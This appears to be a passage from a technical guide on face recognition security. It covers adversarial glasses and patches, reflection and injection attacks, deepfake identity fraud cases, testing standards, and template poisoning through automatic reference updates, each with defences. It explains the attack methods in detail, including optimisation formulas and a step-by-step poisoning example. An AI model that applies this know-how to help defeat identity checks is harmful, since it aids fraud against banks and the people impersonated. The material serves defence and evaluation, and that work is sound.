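Here t is a random combination of pose, lighting and other changes between the pattern and the camera image. The attacker often adds a penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which the camera would blur, and another for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

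The best-known adversarial accessory is a pair of glasses with a printed frame, which Sharif and colleagues presented in 2016. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) credits them with the first study of physical adversarial attacks on face recognition. They attacked a classifier, so their results don't carry over directly to an open-set system.

*Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) used a simulation to measure how pose and lighting affect attacks with adversarial glasses. The researchers built 3D models of faces, put the glasses on them and tried to impersonate other people. The attacker knew the weights of ArcFace but not those of CosFace or FaceNet. The table shows the success rates when the head turned by up to 15 degrees in each direction and the lighting also changed.

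| How the attacker computed the pattern | ArcFace (known) | CosFace (unknown) | FaceNet (unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without averaging over conditions | 48.5% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Averaged over random image changes | 73.7% | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| Averaged over 3D poses and lighting, using a face generator | 84.1% | 19.7% | 31.8% |

Averaging helps the attacker, but knowing the extractor helps much more. Even the best pattern was less than half as successful on an unknown extractor. An operator who uses a freely available extractor unchanged gives the attacker this advantage, because the attacker can download the same weights.

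### Tests on real people

In most recent physical tests, the attacker tried to avoid being recognised and had no access to the target model's weights. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, printed a grey pattern for the forehead. They built it by adding blurred spots one at a time and keeping those that most reduced the similarity scores from ArcFace, which took 10,000 to 20,000 queries. Ten people then wore the pattern while walking towards a camera. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, displayed a pattern on a phone held near the user's mouth. They computed the pattern on three public feature extractors and tested it on a commercial camera they knew nothing about.

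| Accessory | People | Target | What the attacker knew about it | Recognition failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed forehead patch | 10 | ArcFace | Similarity scores | 63% to 72% of frames |
| The same patch | 10 | FaceNet | Nothing | 92% to 99% of frames |
| Pattern on a phone | 5 | Commercial camera | Nothing | 48% or 56% of attempts, depending on the version |

The forehead patch worked better on the unknown extractor, FaceNet, than on the one used to design it. This is due more to FaceNet's weakness than to the patch's design. In a digital test, Kaznacheev and colleagues simply pasted a strip of another person's forehead onto each face, and FaceNet failed in 68.2% of cases, compared with 5.7% for ArcFace.

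Measuring success by the share of frames also overstates how useful the attack is. With the patch, ArcFace still ranked the right person first in 28% to 37% of frames. If each frame had an independent 30% chance of a correct match, ten frames would produce at least one correct match 97% of the time. The true figure is lower because neighbouring frames are similar, but a watchlist camera that examines many frames still has a good chance of recognising the wearer.

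The phone result is also imprecise. All the published success rates are multiples of 4%, so each may come from only 25 results, in which case 48% and 56% would differ by two results. However, Leonenkova and colleagues found that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition, which suggests that the phone did more than cover part of the face.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a larger test, in which Zolfi and colleagues had 30 people wear face masks with one pattern designed to work for everybody. Recognition accuracy fell from 74.83% to 5.72% with a paper mask and 4.61% with a fabric one. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) presents worn patches that attack near-infrared recognition, either to avoid being recognised or to impersonate someone else.

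At a locked door, avoiding recognition only keeps the attacker outside. The tests with the forehead patch, the phone and the face masks therefore matter most for watchlists and for searches meant to find people who have enrolled twice.

### A reflection between the face and the camera

Neither an imitation nor an accessory is necessary if the attacker can add another face optically. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, placed a pane of glass at an angle in front of the camera, so that it reflected a face from a tablet onto the face behind the glass. The camera recorded a mixture:

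image = (1 − R) · face behind the glass + R · face on the tablet

R is the share of light that the glass reflects, here about 9%. For the reflected face to look as bright as the real one, the tablet has to be about ten times as bright as the real face. The tablet in the experiment reached a brightness of 1,000 nits. If skin reflects 40% of the light, a face in an office lit at 500 lux has a brightness of about 64 nits, so the reflection would be brighter than the real face seen through the glass. Under an overcast sky at 10,000 lux, the reflection would add less than a tenth of the light. Lighting the user's face strongly may therefore be a cheap defence, although the experiment did not test it.

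Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that the mixture deceived matchers, PAD and morph detectors at the same time. The result for PAD is weak because the "live" faces were photos on a laptop screen, which are themselves an ordinary presentation attack. The PAD networks flagged fewer than 6.67% of these photos as fakes, so they were already missing a basic attack before anyone added a reflection. The matchers were also set leniently, accepting 1% or 5% of strangers. The attack is worth including in a PAD test, but tests with living people are still needed to show whether it can deceive a properly working system.

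### Cleaning images and its price

An operator can try to remove an adversarial pattern before the image reaches the extractor, for example by compressing or smoothing it. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) compares such methods using FaceNet and two kinds of adversarial patch. The table shows the recognition accuracy for some of these methods.

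| Treatment | Clean images | First patch attack | Second patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 56.3% | 42.8% |
| JPEG compression | 44.1% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Smoothing areas of sharp contrast | 60.9% | 71.9% | 53.5% |

Compression made every result worse. Smoothing raised accuracy under attack but caused errors on 39.1% of clean images. If all errors matter equally, smoothing would reduce total errors against the first attack only when more than 70% of images contained a patch. The paper explains that recognition depends on small local details, which any treatment of the whole picture disturbs. Its own method, DIFFender, locates the patch and restores only that area. It had the highest accuracy under both attacks and remained highly accurate on clean images.

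### Adversarial training and the IJCB challenge

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training so that it learns to resist:

minimise over w the average of [ maximum over δ of L(w, x + δ) ]

Here w are the weights, L is the training error and δ is any change the attacker may make to the image x. For each batch of images, the developer searches for the most harmful δ, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes. If the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The network also learns to ignore small differences between images, including some that distinguish similar people.

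The most useful recent comparison of defences is *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, by Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, which reports on a challenge at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB). The organisers gave participants images altered by ten attack methods, then tested the submitted defences on 11,000 clean pairs of good-quality portraits, 44,000 attacks to avoid recognition and 220,000 impersonation attacks. They computed the gradient-based attacks on an ArcFace model that was not among the targets.

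In one part, participants submitted matchers meant to work despite the attacks. The table compares three of them. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the false non-match rate. The other figures are attack success rates.

| | Blurring the image | Restoring the image with a second network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EER on clean images | 4.11% | 12.90% | 39.24% |
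| Avoiding recognition: grid of black lines | 71.09% | 73.15% | 53.83% |
| Avoiding recognition: damaged pixel values | 81.75% | 99.95% | 94.98% |
| Avoiding recognition: noise in small patches | 40.63% | 27.57% | 41.15% |
| Avoiding recognition: noise computed at several image scales | 14.00% | 20.81% | 41.30% |
| Impersonation: noise in small patches | 19.84% | 13.87% | 46.82% |
| Impersonation: noise computed at several image scales | 6.10% | 10.86% | 47.08% |

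The EER of the matcher with adversarial training rose by less than two percentage points under the four attacks that add computed noise. But the matcher was wrong in almost four out of ten comparisons even on clean images, which makes it useless for access control. Adversarial training may not be the only cause of this high error rate. The winning team started from an extractor already trained on CASIA-WebFace and blurred the images, so it had a much better matcher before any attack. No team entered the same matcher with and without its defence, so the separate effects of adversarial training and blurring are unknown. There is other evidence that training against attacks can reduce accuracy, because when the FIBA researchers trained an extractor to resist patterns worn on the face, its ordinary accuracy eventually collapsed.

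The other part of the challenge tested detectors that label an image as clean or altered. The best one missed 0.19% of altered images and wrongly flagged 3.47% of clean ones. Another wrongly flagged 0.43% of clean images but missed 8.73% of altered ones, mainly those with the grid of black lines, which did not appear in the training data. If an operator added the best detector to a system that already turns away about 5% of genuine users, and the errors were independent, the system would turn away about 8% of them.

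These detection rates probably don't apply to accessories. All the attacks altered image files, and a detector can learn the fine noise that such changes leave. A camera that photographs a printed pattern records an ordinary object, not that noise. One of the four attacks in the final test, the noise in small patches, was also in the material that Tremoço and colleagues gave to participants, although they describe the attacks in that test as unseen.

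### Defences against an attacker who adapts

BSI states that no effective defence exists against attackers who adapt to countermeasures, although countermeasures can make an attack take more effort. An attacker who knows about a detector can include it in the optimisation:

maximise the average of [ cos( f(t(x with p)), r ) − λ · d(t(x with p)) ]

Here d is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much similarity the attacker will give up to stay undetected. The attacker can add the PAD score in the same way. A defence stops this attack only if no pattern achieves high similarity and low suspicion at once. The IJCB challenge doesn't show whether any defence meets this condition, because its organisers generated the attacks without adapting them to the defences.

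The clearest later evidence comes from object detection, where networks find things such as people or cars in a picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) attacked patch defences using full knowledge of how they worked. The attacks got past many of the defences, and easily bypassed one that cuts out suspected patches. Defences held up better if they used complex or partly random models, or relied on properties that all effective patches share. This suggests that BSI's statement is too sweeping for some tasks, but a face matcher has to distinguish much finer details than an object detector.

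Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that a certain kind of change, such as one patch up to a certain size, cannot alter the result. The proof does not cover other kinds of change. One way to get this guarantee is to cover each part of the image in turn and accept only if the result stays the same. This would make face recognition less accurate, because covering the eyes and nose removes much of what distinguishes people. Either many genuine users would fail the test, or the threshold would have to be so low that strangers passed it.

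Looking at the face from several directions is more promising, because an adversarial pattern then has to work from every view. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) describes a system that gathers further views before it decides. It did better than earlier defences not trained on the attacks, both on clean images and against adversarial patches. However, the simulation by Yang and colleagues shows that attackers can also optimise for changes of pose.

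For face recognition, BSI's statement therefore still holds as a planning assumption. Its claim that countermeasures raise the attacker's effort is correct for some of them, but operators shouldn't assume it for every product labelled "adversarial defence", because JPEG compression made the attacker's work easier in the comparison above.

Measures outside the neural networks are often the cheapest way to make an attack harder. Before a second attempt, staff or software can ask users, as at enrolment, to take off hats and anything that covers the face, and to put away their phones. Users who need glasses can take them off for the picture. At an unattended door, requiring a card or PIN as well stops an attacker from getting in by fooling the face recognition alone, whether with a mask, an accessory or a pane of glass.

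## Detecting images injected behind the camera

PAD examines what is in front of the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's image before it reaches the feature extractor, so there is no paper, screen or mask for a depth sensor or an infrared camera to detect. If the attacker injects a recording of a real person, the video contains natural blinking and a genuine pulse.

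PAD software still analyses the injected image, so it may detect a crude fake. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* says this provides some protection but is not sufficient.

The attacker normally needs some control over the device that takes the picture. At a border gate, the authority owns the camera and a guard may be nearby. When someone opens a bank account on a phone, the camera belongs to the applicant, who may be the attacker.

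Good presentation attack detection (PAD) makes injection more attractive. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the test laboratory CLR Labs explained that modern liveness detection easily recognises a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Injection is also easier to repeat, because a working set-up needs only a new face, whereas a mask has to be made for each victim and held up each time.

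### Where a false image can enter

An attacker can insert a false image at three points:

- **In place of the camera.** Software on a computer can pose as a webcam and play any video. A program that imitates a whole phone can do the same to a mobile app.
- **In the app.** On a phone whose built-in protections the owner has removed, other software can intercept the app's request for a picture and return a different one.
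- **On the way to the server.** The attacker bypasses the camera and sends images to the server in the form the app would use. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the attacker controls one end of it.

Computers are easier to attack than phones, according to ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), an early draft of an international standard. A mobile app can also usually check more about its device than a web page can. An operator that offers both an app and a web page should therefore expect attackers to choose the web page.

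The injected image can be a deepfake, in which AI has generated or altered the face, or it can be a real picture. At a panel covered in Biometric Update's *IAD procurement, testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*, Filip Stiglic of the supplier Innovatrics pointed out that attackers can inject pictures of people who were filmed without knowing it. A deepfake detector would not flag these pictures because they are real.

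### Face swaps that follow instructions

Random instructions work well against prepared videos, which seldom show the right movements in the right order. With real-time face swapping, however, an attacker can follow the instructions live. The software tracks the attacker's face and draws the victim's face over it with the same pose and expression, so when the attacker turns left as instructed, the victim's face turns left too. The attacker can also talk to an employee on a video call while showing the victim's face.

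Live face swaps are lower in quality than prepared videos because the attacker has less time to correct them, only about 33 milliseconds per frame at 30 frames per second. The ISO/IEC draft notes that live fakes usually have many defects and suggests asking users to move an object in front of their face, which makes defects more likely.

Spanish police arrested a man in Murcia who is accused of using this method on a company that issues digital certificates. According to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026), he made 38 attempts in the names of more than 30 people. In video calls, software changed his face to match the photo on a forged identity card. The card was a physical object in front of the webcam, lit with coloured bulbs to imitate security features.

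The investigation began when the company reported suspicious requests. During one call, the face swap failed briefly and exposed the man's real face. Investigators also found more than 320 phone lines linked to 24 devices. The police have not said how many of the 38 attempts succeeded.

### Fraud with still pictures

A fraudster doesn't need live video if the bank accepts a selfie. On 17 June 2026, a court in Amsterdam sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended, for using deepfake photos to open 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names (Drimble, *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers*, 2026). He also has to pay the bank over 13,000 euros, which doesn't include what other victims lost when criminals used the accounts for phone scams, posing as bank staff.

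Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* describes three methods used by a man who was sentenced to prison for defrauding the bank ABN Amro with deepfakes. He submitted selfies that blended his face with the one on the identity document. He also pasted other photos of the victims onto documents, and replaced the document photo with a blend of his face and the victim's. Prosecutors called this the injection of false biometric data, according to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank*.

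The bank began investigating in May 2025 after an internal alert about one account. The passport showed a woman and the selfie showed a man. Even a simple comparison of the two should have stopped that application.

Two controls from enrolment might have stopped more of them. The man had obtained some of the documents by posing as a landlord and asking prospective tenants for a copy. A copy has no chip, so an app that read the passport chip would have stopped him wherever he had only a copy. The bank could also have searched for duplicate faces among new customers. The geometry of morphs gives two ideal blends of one man with different strangers a cosine similarity of 0.5. If he used two photos of himself with a similarity of 0.6, the value falls to 0.3, barely above the example threshold of 0.28, so the search would probably have found only some of the accounts.

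A case in India shows why the entry point matters. Police in Ahmedabad arrested members of a gang accused of turning photos into videos of blinking faces to take over accounts in Aadhaar, India's national identity system. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports that the gang played the videos on screens during the official check. This was a presentation attack, so a search for a false camera would have found nothing. Techlusive's *How AI deepfake scam used Aadhaar to take loans without victims knowing* (2026) reports that the fraud was discovered when a businessman stopped receiving one-time codes. The gang usually took out loans of 25,000 to 50,000 rupees, and some operators of the official equipment allegedly helped for a commission.

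None of these accounts credits an automatic deepfake detector with the discovery. Detectors may still be useful, because the attacks they stop rarely reach court.

### How fast the attacks are growing

The suppliers that publish dramatic growth figures for attacks also sell defences against them. iProov (2025), for example, reported that face swap attacks rose by 704% from the first to the second half of 2023 and by another 300% in 2024. Such percentages depend on how many attacks there were at the start, how many customers the supplier had and how many attacks its software recognised.

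Forecasts can also change as people repeat them. Biometric Update's *Identomat proves IAD capability with High-level certification against CEN/TS 18099* cites a market report that predicts 301 million injection attempts and more than 4 billion checks a year by 2028. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* says the same report predicts more than 4 billion attacks. The second version probably confuses checks with attacks, which makes the threat look 13 times as large. An operator should use its own counts of confirmed fraud rather than these forecasts.

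### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

A deepfake detector looks for traces such as blur around the mouth and eyes, inconsistent skin tone or an unexpected image resolution. It learns most of these from examples, so it can perform much worse on images from a new generator than on images from the generators used in training.

In NIST's 2025 results, the detection rates of single-image morph detectors fell from up to 100% to well below 40% on morphs made with unfamiliar software. These figures don't apply directly to face swaps and fully generated faces, which leave different traces. A supplier who claims a high detection rate should still have to show that it holds for generators absent from the training data, because attackers can try new generators until one works.

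No international standard exists yet for measuring this. ISO/IEC has approved a separate project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, for testing deepfake detectors in biometric systems. Until it is finished, a buyer can ask the supplier to leave one generator's images out of training and report the detection rate on those images alone. Repeating this with several generators shows whether one good result was luck.

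### Controls when the attacker owns the device

Each control replaces one party the operator must trust with another. The table assumes an attacker who can change everything on the phone or computer except secrets inside a protected chip.

| Control | Whom the operator must trust | What the attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the device and app are unaltered | Manufacturer of the device and its operating system | Falsify any check that the app makes itself; a proof signed by a protected chip is harder to forge |
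| Image signed at capture | Manufacturer of the camera and holder of the signing keys | Get a false image signed, unless the camera itself does the signing |
| Random light or movement challenge | Operator's server, which chooses the challenge and judges the response | Respond with a live face swap and falsify the phone's sensor data |
| Server-side check of the video | Supplier of the detector | Send any video, including one made to deceive the detector |
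| Supervised check | Trained staff and the owner of the camera they use | Repeat the attack if the check is a video call; very little if it takes place at a branch |

An app can check for virtual cameras, phone emulators and phones whose built-in protections have been removed, but an attacker who controls the device can change the result. Device attestation gives stronger evidence that the device is unaltered. The server sends a fresh random number, and a protected chip in the phone signs it together with a description of the phone's software. The server checks the signature using the manufacturer's certificate. The random number prevents the attacker from reusing an old response.

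Attestation fails if the attacker extracts the key or exploits a flaw that the description doesn't reveal. It also doesn't verify what is in front of the camera, so the operator still needs PAD to detect an attacker who points an unaltered phone at a screen. Some genuine users have devices that can't provide attestation. If the operator accepts them without it, attackers will claim to have such devices too, so these applicants need a different check.

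**Images signed at capture.** If the app signs the image, the signature protects it on the way to the server, but a virtual camera can supply a false image before the app signs it. To prevent this, the camera itself has to sign the image, together with a random number from the server. Experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider this technically possible but don't expect it to become mandatory soon. Many consumer cameras have no such protection.

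**Random challenges.** The server can make the screen flash in random colours and check whether they appear on the skin, or ask the user to move. It can also compare movement in the image with the phone's motion sensor readings. If the picture is 1,080 pixels wide and covers 70 degrees, turning the phone by 2 degrees should shift distant objects near the centre by about 27 pixels. A prepared video won't show this shift at the right moment.

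An attacker who controls the phone can falsify the sensor data to fit the video. The server should still choose the challenge and analyse the response, because software on the phone could reveal the challenge early or falsely report success. Against a live face swap, the challenge helps mainly by causing visible faults.

An attacker can't change a detector that runs on the server but can choose what to send it. The server should therefore also check evidence from outside the image, such as many applications from one device or a location that doesn't fit the identity document. In *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, Haider refers to a 2024 alert from the US financial crime agency FinCEN that lists a third-party webcam plug-in and inconsistent location data as warning signs. A single sign is not proof, because many honest people use webcam software for work.

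Even a good detector can flag more honest users than attackers when attacks are rare. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* reports that Innovatrics' iPhone software missed no attacks and wrongly flagged 1.3% of users in a laboratory test. If a bank received one million applications a year, 1,000 of them with injected images, software with those error rates would catch all 1,000 but also flag about 13,000 honest applicants. Only about one in 14 flagged applications would be an attack.

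Rejecting everyone who is flagged would therefore be unfair, and staff can't reliably recognise deepfakes by eye. Haider, who works for a supplier, recommends a fixed procedure that can include a call to an independently verified phone number or a visit to a branch. He also suggests taking a new picture with another device, but this helps little if the attacker owns that device too. The branch visit is the strongest option because the bank controls the camera, as with supervised passport photos. Low payment limits on new accounts reduce the damage from undetected attacks.

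### What CEN/TS 18099 tests

CEN/TS 18099:2024 is the European specification for testing injection attack detection. CEN published it in November 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, it covers attacks that inject data between the camera and the feature extractor. It excludes presentation attacks, which ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers, so a product needs to be tested against both kinds of attack.

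It also excludes the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips. Device attestation and signed images depend on these mechanisms, so a buyer needs separate evidence for them.

The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European document. The 2024 draft separates attack methods, the ways of getting an image into the system, from attack instruments, the false images themselves. A product can defend against either, but the draft recommends both. It describes three levels of evaluation:

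| Level | Kinds of false image | Injection methods | Time for the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, basic | None; a statement of conformity is enough | None | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory |
| 2, substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| 3, high | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

The laboratory searches for successful attacks. If an attack succeeds once and the laboratory can repeat it, the product has a vulnerability. The laboratory then rates the attack's difficulty by adding points for time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment and other factors. Only attacks rated at or below the level of the evaluation count, so a product can pass at level 2 even though the laboratory broke it with a more difficult attack. Better tools reduce the time and expertise an attack requires, so an attack that was too difficult to count may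 count a year later.

A product can also pass without being able to recognise false images. If the laboratory can't inject anything in the time available, the draft doesn't require it to make the images. The product may then pass on its device checks alone, and an attacker who later gets past those checks would face an untested detector.

The draft defines error rates only for genuine users. It suggests that a product should not get a positive result if it wrongly rejects more than, for instance, 15% of them. A supplier who advertises a 0% rate of missed attacks should therefore state the number of attempts, because 30 failed attacks support a much weaker claim than 3,000. The buyer should also ask which platform the laboratory tested, since a result for an iPhone app is little evidence of how the product performs on a web page.

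ISO/IEC 25456 is still a working draft, according to ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*. ISO members approved the project in a vote that closed in December 2024. A joint group of security and biometrics experts prepared the first working draft in April 2025, and the comment period ended that June. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned year of publication. Until then, laboratories generally test against the European specification.

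The European test may soon be hard for EU banks to avoid. Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow* reports claims by the supplier Veridas that ETSI TS 119 461, a European standard for remote identity checks, requires the test, and that financial institutions must comply with new anti-money-laundering rules from 10 July 2027. Veridas has an interest in this reading because it already holds a certificate, so a bank should check the requirement with its regulator.

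### What NIST requires

The US *Digital Identity Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-63-4, 2025) cover injection in their part on identity checks, SP 800-63A-4. They use "shall" for what a provider must do to comply and "should" for what they recommend.

For every remote check that uses document images, biometrics or video, providers must:

- use technical controls that increase confidence that the images come from a genuine sensor, for example by detecting virtual cameras, emulators and phones with their protections removed
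- analyse all submitted images and videos for signs of manipulation
- test automated image analysis on both forged and genuine material, and document the kinds of forgery tested and the share missed
- send data only over authenticated and protected channels.

Organisations that rely on the provider's checks can request the results for forged material. If an employee supervises the check by video, the provider must also train staff to notice signs such as delays and mismatched skin tones. The check must also include random requests, such as asking the person to move an object in front of their face.

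NIST recommends but does not require device attestation and camera authentication. It also recommends that when applicants fail a fraud check in an unsupervised process, providers offer them help from a trained employee, whom it calls a trusted referee.

NIST's guidelines require providers to measure the share of injected or generated images they miss, but set no maximum. A provider could therefore comply with a detector that misses half of the forgeries, as long as it documents the result. The guidelines do set numerical limits for several other errors. The matcher may accept at most one stranger in 10,000, and fewer than 7% of presentation attacks may succeed. A bank or public authority that relies on a provider should request the figures for each kind of forgery and set its own limit in the contract.

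## Monitoring, updating and retiring the system

A system that has passed all its tests can still become less accurate or less secure in use. Enrolled people age, the operator moves or replaces cameras, and attackers find methods that the PAD network was not trained on. Operators therefore update references, thresholds and models, and each update gives an attacker another chance to change the system.

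### How quickly references go out of date

BSI and Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University test biometric systems at a Biometrics Evaluation Centre (BEZ), where the same volunteers return over several years. Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, analysed 2,476 frontal studio portraits taken there between June 2022 and February 2025. On a scale from 0 to 1, a commercial matcher gave pairs of portraits an average score of 0.99 when they showed the same person and 0.06 when they showed different people. The researchers consider 0.755 a realistic threshold.

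Portraits taken in the first year after enrolment scored an average of 0.009 below the perfect score of 1, compared with 0.015 in the second year and 0.016 in the third. The largest single shortfall was 0.069, which still left a score of about 0.93. Scores varied more from day to day than over the whole period, although they declined faster with open-source matchers than with commercial ones.

Schulz and colleagues conclude that people need to re-enrol periodically, and say that the decline fits the EU's renewal periods for identity cards. The figures for this commercial matcher hardly support that, because at the rate of decline between the first and third years, the average score would take more than 70 years to reach the threshold. But a straight-line forecast is poor over such a long period, and studio portraits leave a much wider margin than pictures from a badly lit entrance.

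The position of the camera mattered far more than three years of ageing. When Schulz and colleagues compared frontal portraits with pictures taken at the same moment from 45 degrees below, the system rejected 17.1% of the pictures, mostly because it couldn't process them. It rejected about 1% of those taken from 45 degrees to the side. An operator who sees more rejections after a renovation should therefore check the cameras before asking anyone to re-enrol.

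Over longer periods and with ordinary photos, updating helps if the system selects new images carefully. In *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?*, Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2020) used daily photos that 46 people had published over up to 12 years. With FaceNet, an older extractor, the equal error rate averaged 2.54% without updates. Adding every accepted image raised it slightly, to 2.70%, probably because images of other people got into the references even without an attack. Keeping only the five images closest to each person's average reduced the error rate to 0.62%.

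### Moving a reference step by step

Many systems update their stored references automatically. Face ID may use the data from a successful match for a limited number of further matches, according to Apple's *Facial matching security*. If a match narrowly fails and the user then enters the passcode, the phone takes another picture and adds its data to the stored reference.

An attacker can exploit automatic updates with a series of disguises. Each disguise looks enough like the owner for the system to accept it, and also moves the reference a little towards the attacker's own face. Suppose, for simplicity, that all embeddings lie on a line. The owner's ten reference samples are at 0 and the attacker's face is at 1.3. The matcher accepts any face within 1.0 of the average of the samples and then adds it to them. Each new sample moves the average by

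movement = (position of the sample − old average) / (number of samples, including the new one)

The attacker chooses each disguise so that it is exactly 1.0 from the current average.

| Input | Position of the disguised face | New average | Distance from the attacker's undisguised face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.17 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 0.98 |

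After four inputs, the system accepts the attacker without a disguise. It still accepts the owner, who is only 0.32 from the new average and notices nothing. A cautious attacker who stays within 0.8 of the average needs five inputs. If the reference contained 100 samples instead of ten, the attack in the table would take 36 inputs.

Some matchers compare a face with the closest sample instead of the average. One input is then enough in this example, because the first disguised face becomes a sample at 1.0, only 0.3 from the attacker's own face.

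### What the experiment found

*Biometric Backdoors* tested the attack on 1,000 attacker-victim pairs from a public photo dataset, with ten reference images per victim. The attacker knew the extractor and the type of matcher and had one photo of the victim, but did not know the stored reference. Software drew coloured glasses on the attacker's photos and changed the pattern for each input. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the matcher accepted at least half of the attacker's photos without glasses. The table shows the success rates for FaceNet, with rejected inputs included in the count.

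| What the matcher compares with | After 1 input | After 3 inputs | After 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the samples | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Average, with recent samples counting more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Closest sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| Closest sample, with recent samples counting more | 86% | 97% | 97% |

The false match and false non-match rates hardly changed during the attack, so an operator who watches only those rates would miss it.

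When the attacker designed the glasses on a different extractor from the target's, the success rate after ten inputs was only 5% to 30%, and the attacker could still practise on the target system to learn how far each step could go. The attack would probably succeed less often against a well-protected system, because the thresholds tested were lenient, accepting roughly 1% of strangers, and nobody wore real glasses in front of a camera with PAD.

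Biggio, Fumera and colleagues had already shown in 2012 that an attacker could poison the references of a simple face matcher. Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) extended the attack to several references per person in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*. Later research is sparse, and *Comprehensive Survey* (2023) names only *LOPA* and *Biometric Backdoors* in its passage on such attacks. *LOPA* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to fingerprints to lock owners out, and the share of genuine attempts that the system accepted fell by 42.86%.

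New proposals for automatic updating don't always consider the attack. *Let the Gallery Learn Itself* (Huang and Xiang, 2026) keeps the original reference permanently and lets the system add up to 30 samples from later matches, so that it can recognise people from the side. In simulated 45-degree side views, the share of people it identified correctly rose from 71.2% to 94.5%. But the method compares each face with the closest sample, which is the most vulnerable design in the table, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker.

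### Stopping poisoned updates

The detection method in *Biometric Backdoors* checks whether successive updates pull the reference in the same direction, as all the attacker's inputs do. For each update, the system calculates the direction from the average to the new sample, then the cosine similarity between this direction and that of the previous update. A high value suggests poisoning, because ordinary changes in pose and lighting usually shift samples in different directions.

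The method detected over 99% of attacks by the second input, when the matcher still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised photos. Its equal error rate for single updates was 5.4% to 7.9%, depending on the extractor. Glasses, especially sunglasses, raised the rate to as much as 14.6%, because they also shift a face consistently in one direction. At an error rate of 7.7%, a company with 1,000 employees and one update per person per day would get about 77 false alarms a day. The system should therefore discard suspicious updates and alert staff only if they recur for the same person.

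The method has two weaknesses that its error rates don't reflect. It has to compare two updates, so it can't stop the 40% of attacks on a closest-sample matcher that succeed with the first input. The tests also used uninterrupted series of poisoned inputs. If the owner logs in between them, consecutive updates no longer point the same way, and an adaptive attacker could wait for such a login.

A fixed limit on the total movement is harder to evade. In the example above, suppose the system adds a sample only if it is within 0.25 of the original enrolment average. The average can never move more than 0.25, so the attacker stays at least 1.05 away. This protects a closest-sample matcher too. A limit of 1.0 would be too loose, because the attacker would get in after five inputs. However, a strict limit also prevents the system from learning large genuine changes, such as a new beard.

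For those, the system can require a second factor before updating, as Windows Hello does with a PIN or password. This helps only if the attacker doesn't know the PIN or password. Keeping the original reference, as Huang and Xiang do, preserves the owner's access but doesn't keep the attacker's samples out. Discarding added samples after a while, as Apple does, eventually removes poisoned ones, but an attacker who logs in often enough can add more.

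### What to log

No single signal proves an attack, so for each attempt the system should record the time, the camera or device, the claimed identity, the matcher and PAD scores, the thresholds and the version of each network. It should also record every change to a reference.

| Signal | Attack it may reveal | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted scores just above the threshold | Poisoned updates, a morph used as the reference | Ageing, poor light, a bad enrolment photo |
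| Repeated failures | Attempts to impersonate someone | Changed appearance, a dirty or badly placed camera |
| One face matching several identities | Enrolment under two names, a pattern or trigger on the face | Twins, a threshold that is too low |
| Changed PAD scores | A new kind of fake, altered software | New lighting or a new phone model |
| Many similar queries from one account | A search for an image that raises the score | A faulty app that resends pictures |

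Timing helps distinguish these causes. If one person's scores have been low since enrolment, the reference is probably bad, whereas a slow decline suggests ageing. If everyone's scores drop on the same day, the cause is more likely a camera or a software update.

Repeated failures are rarely due to chance. With an FNMR of 2% and independent attempts, a genuine user has about a three-in-a-billion chance of failing five times in a row. People who fail that often have usually changed their appearance or are using a bad camera. iPhones require the passcode after five failed matches, according to Apple's *FaceID Security Guide*. The operator should count failures by device as well as by identity, or an attacker could try each of 1,000 identities once without triggering an alarm.

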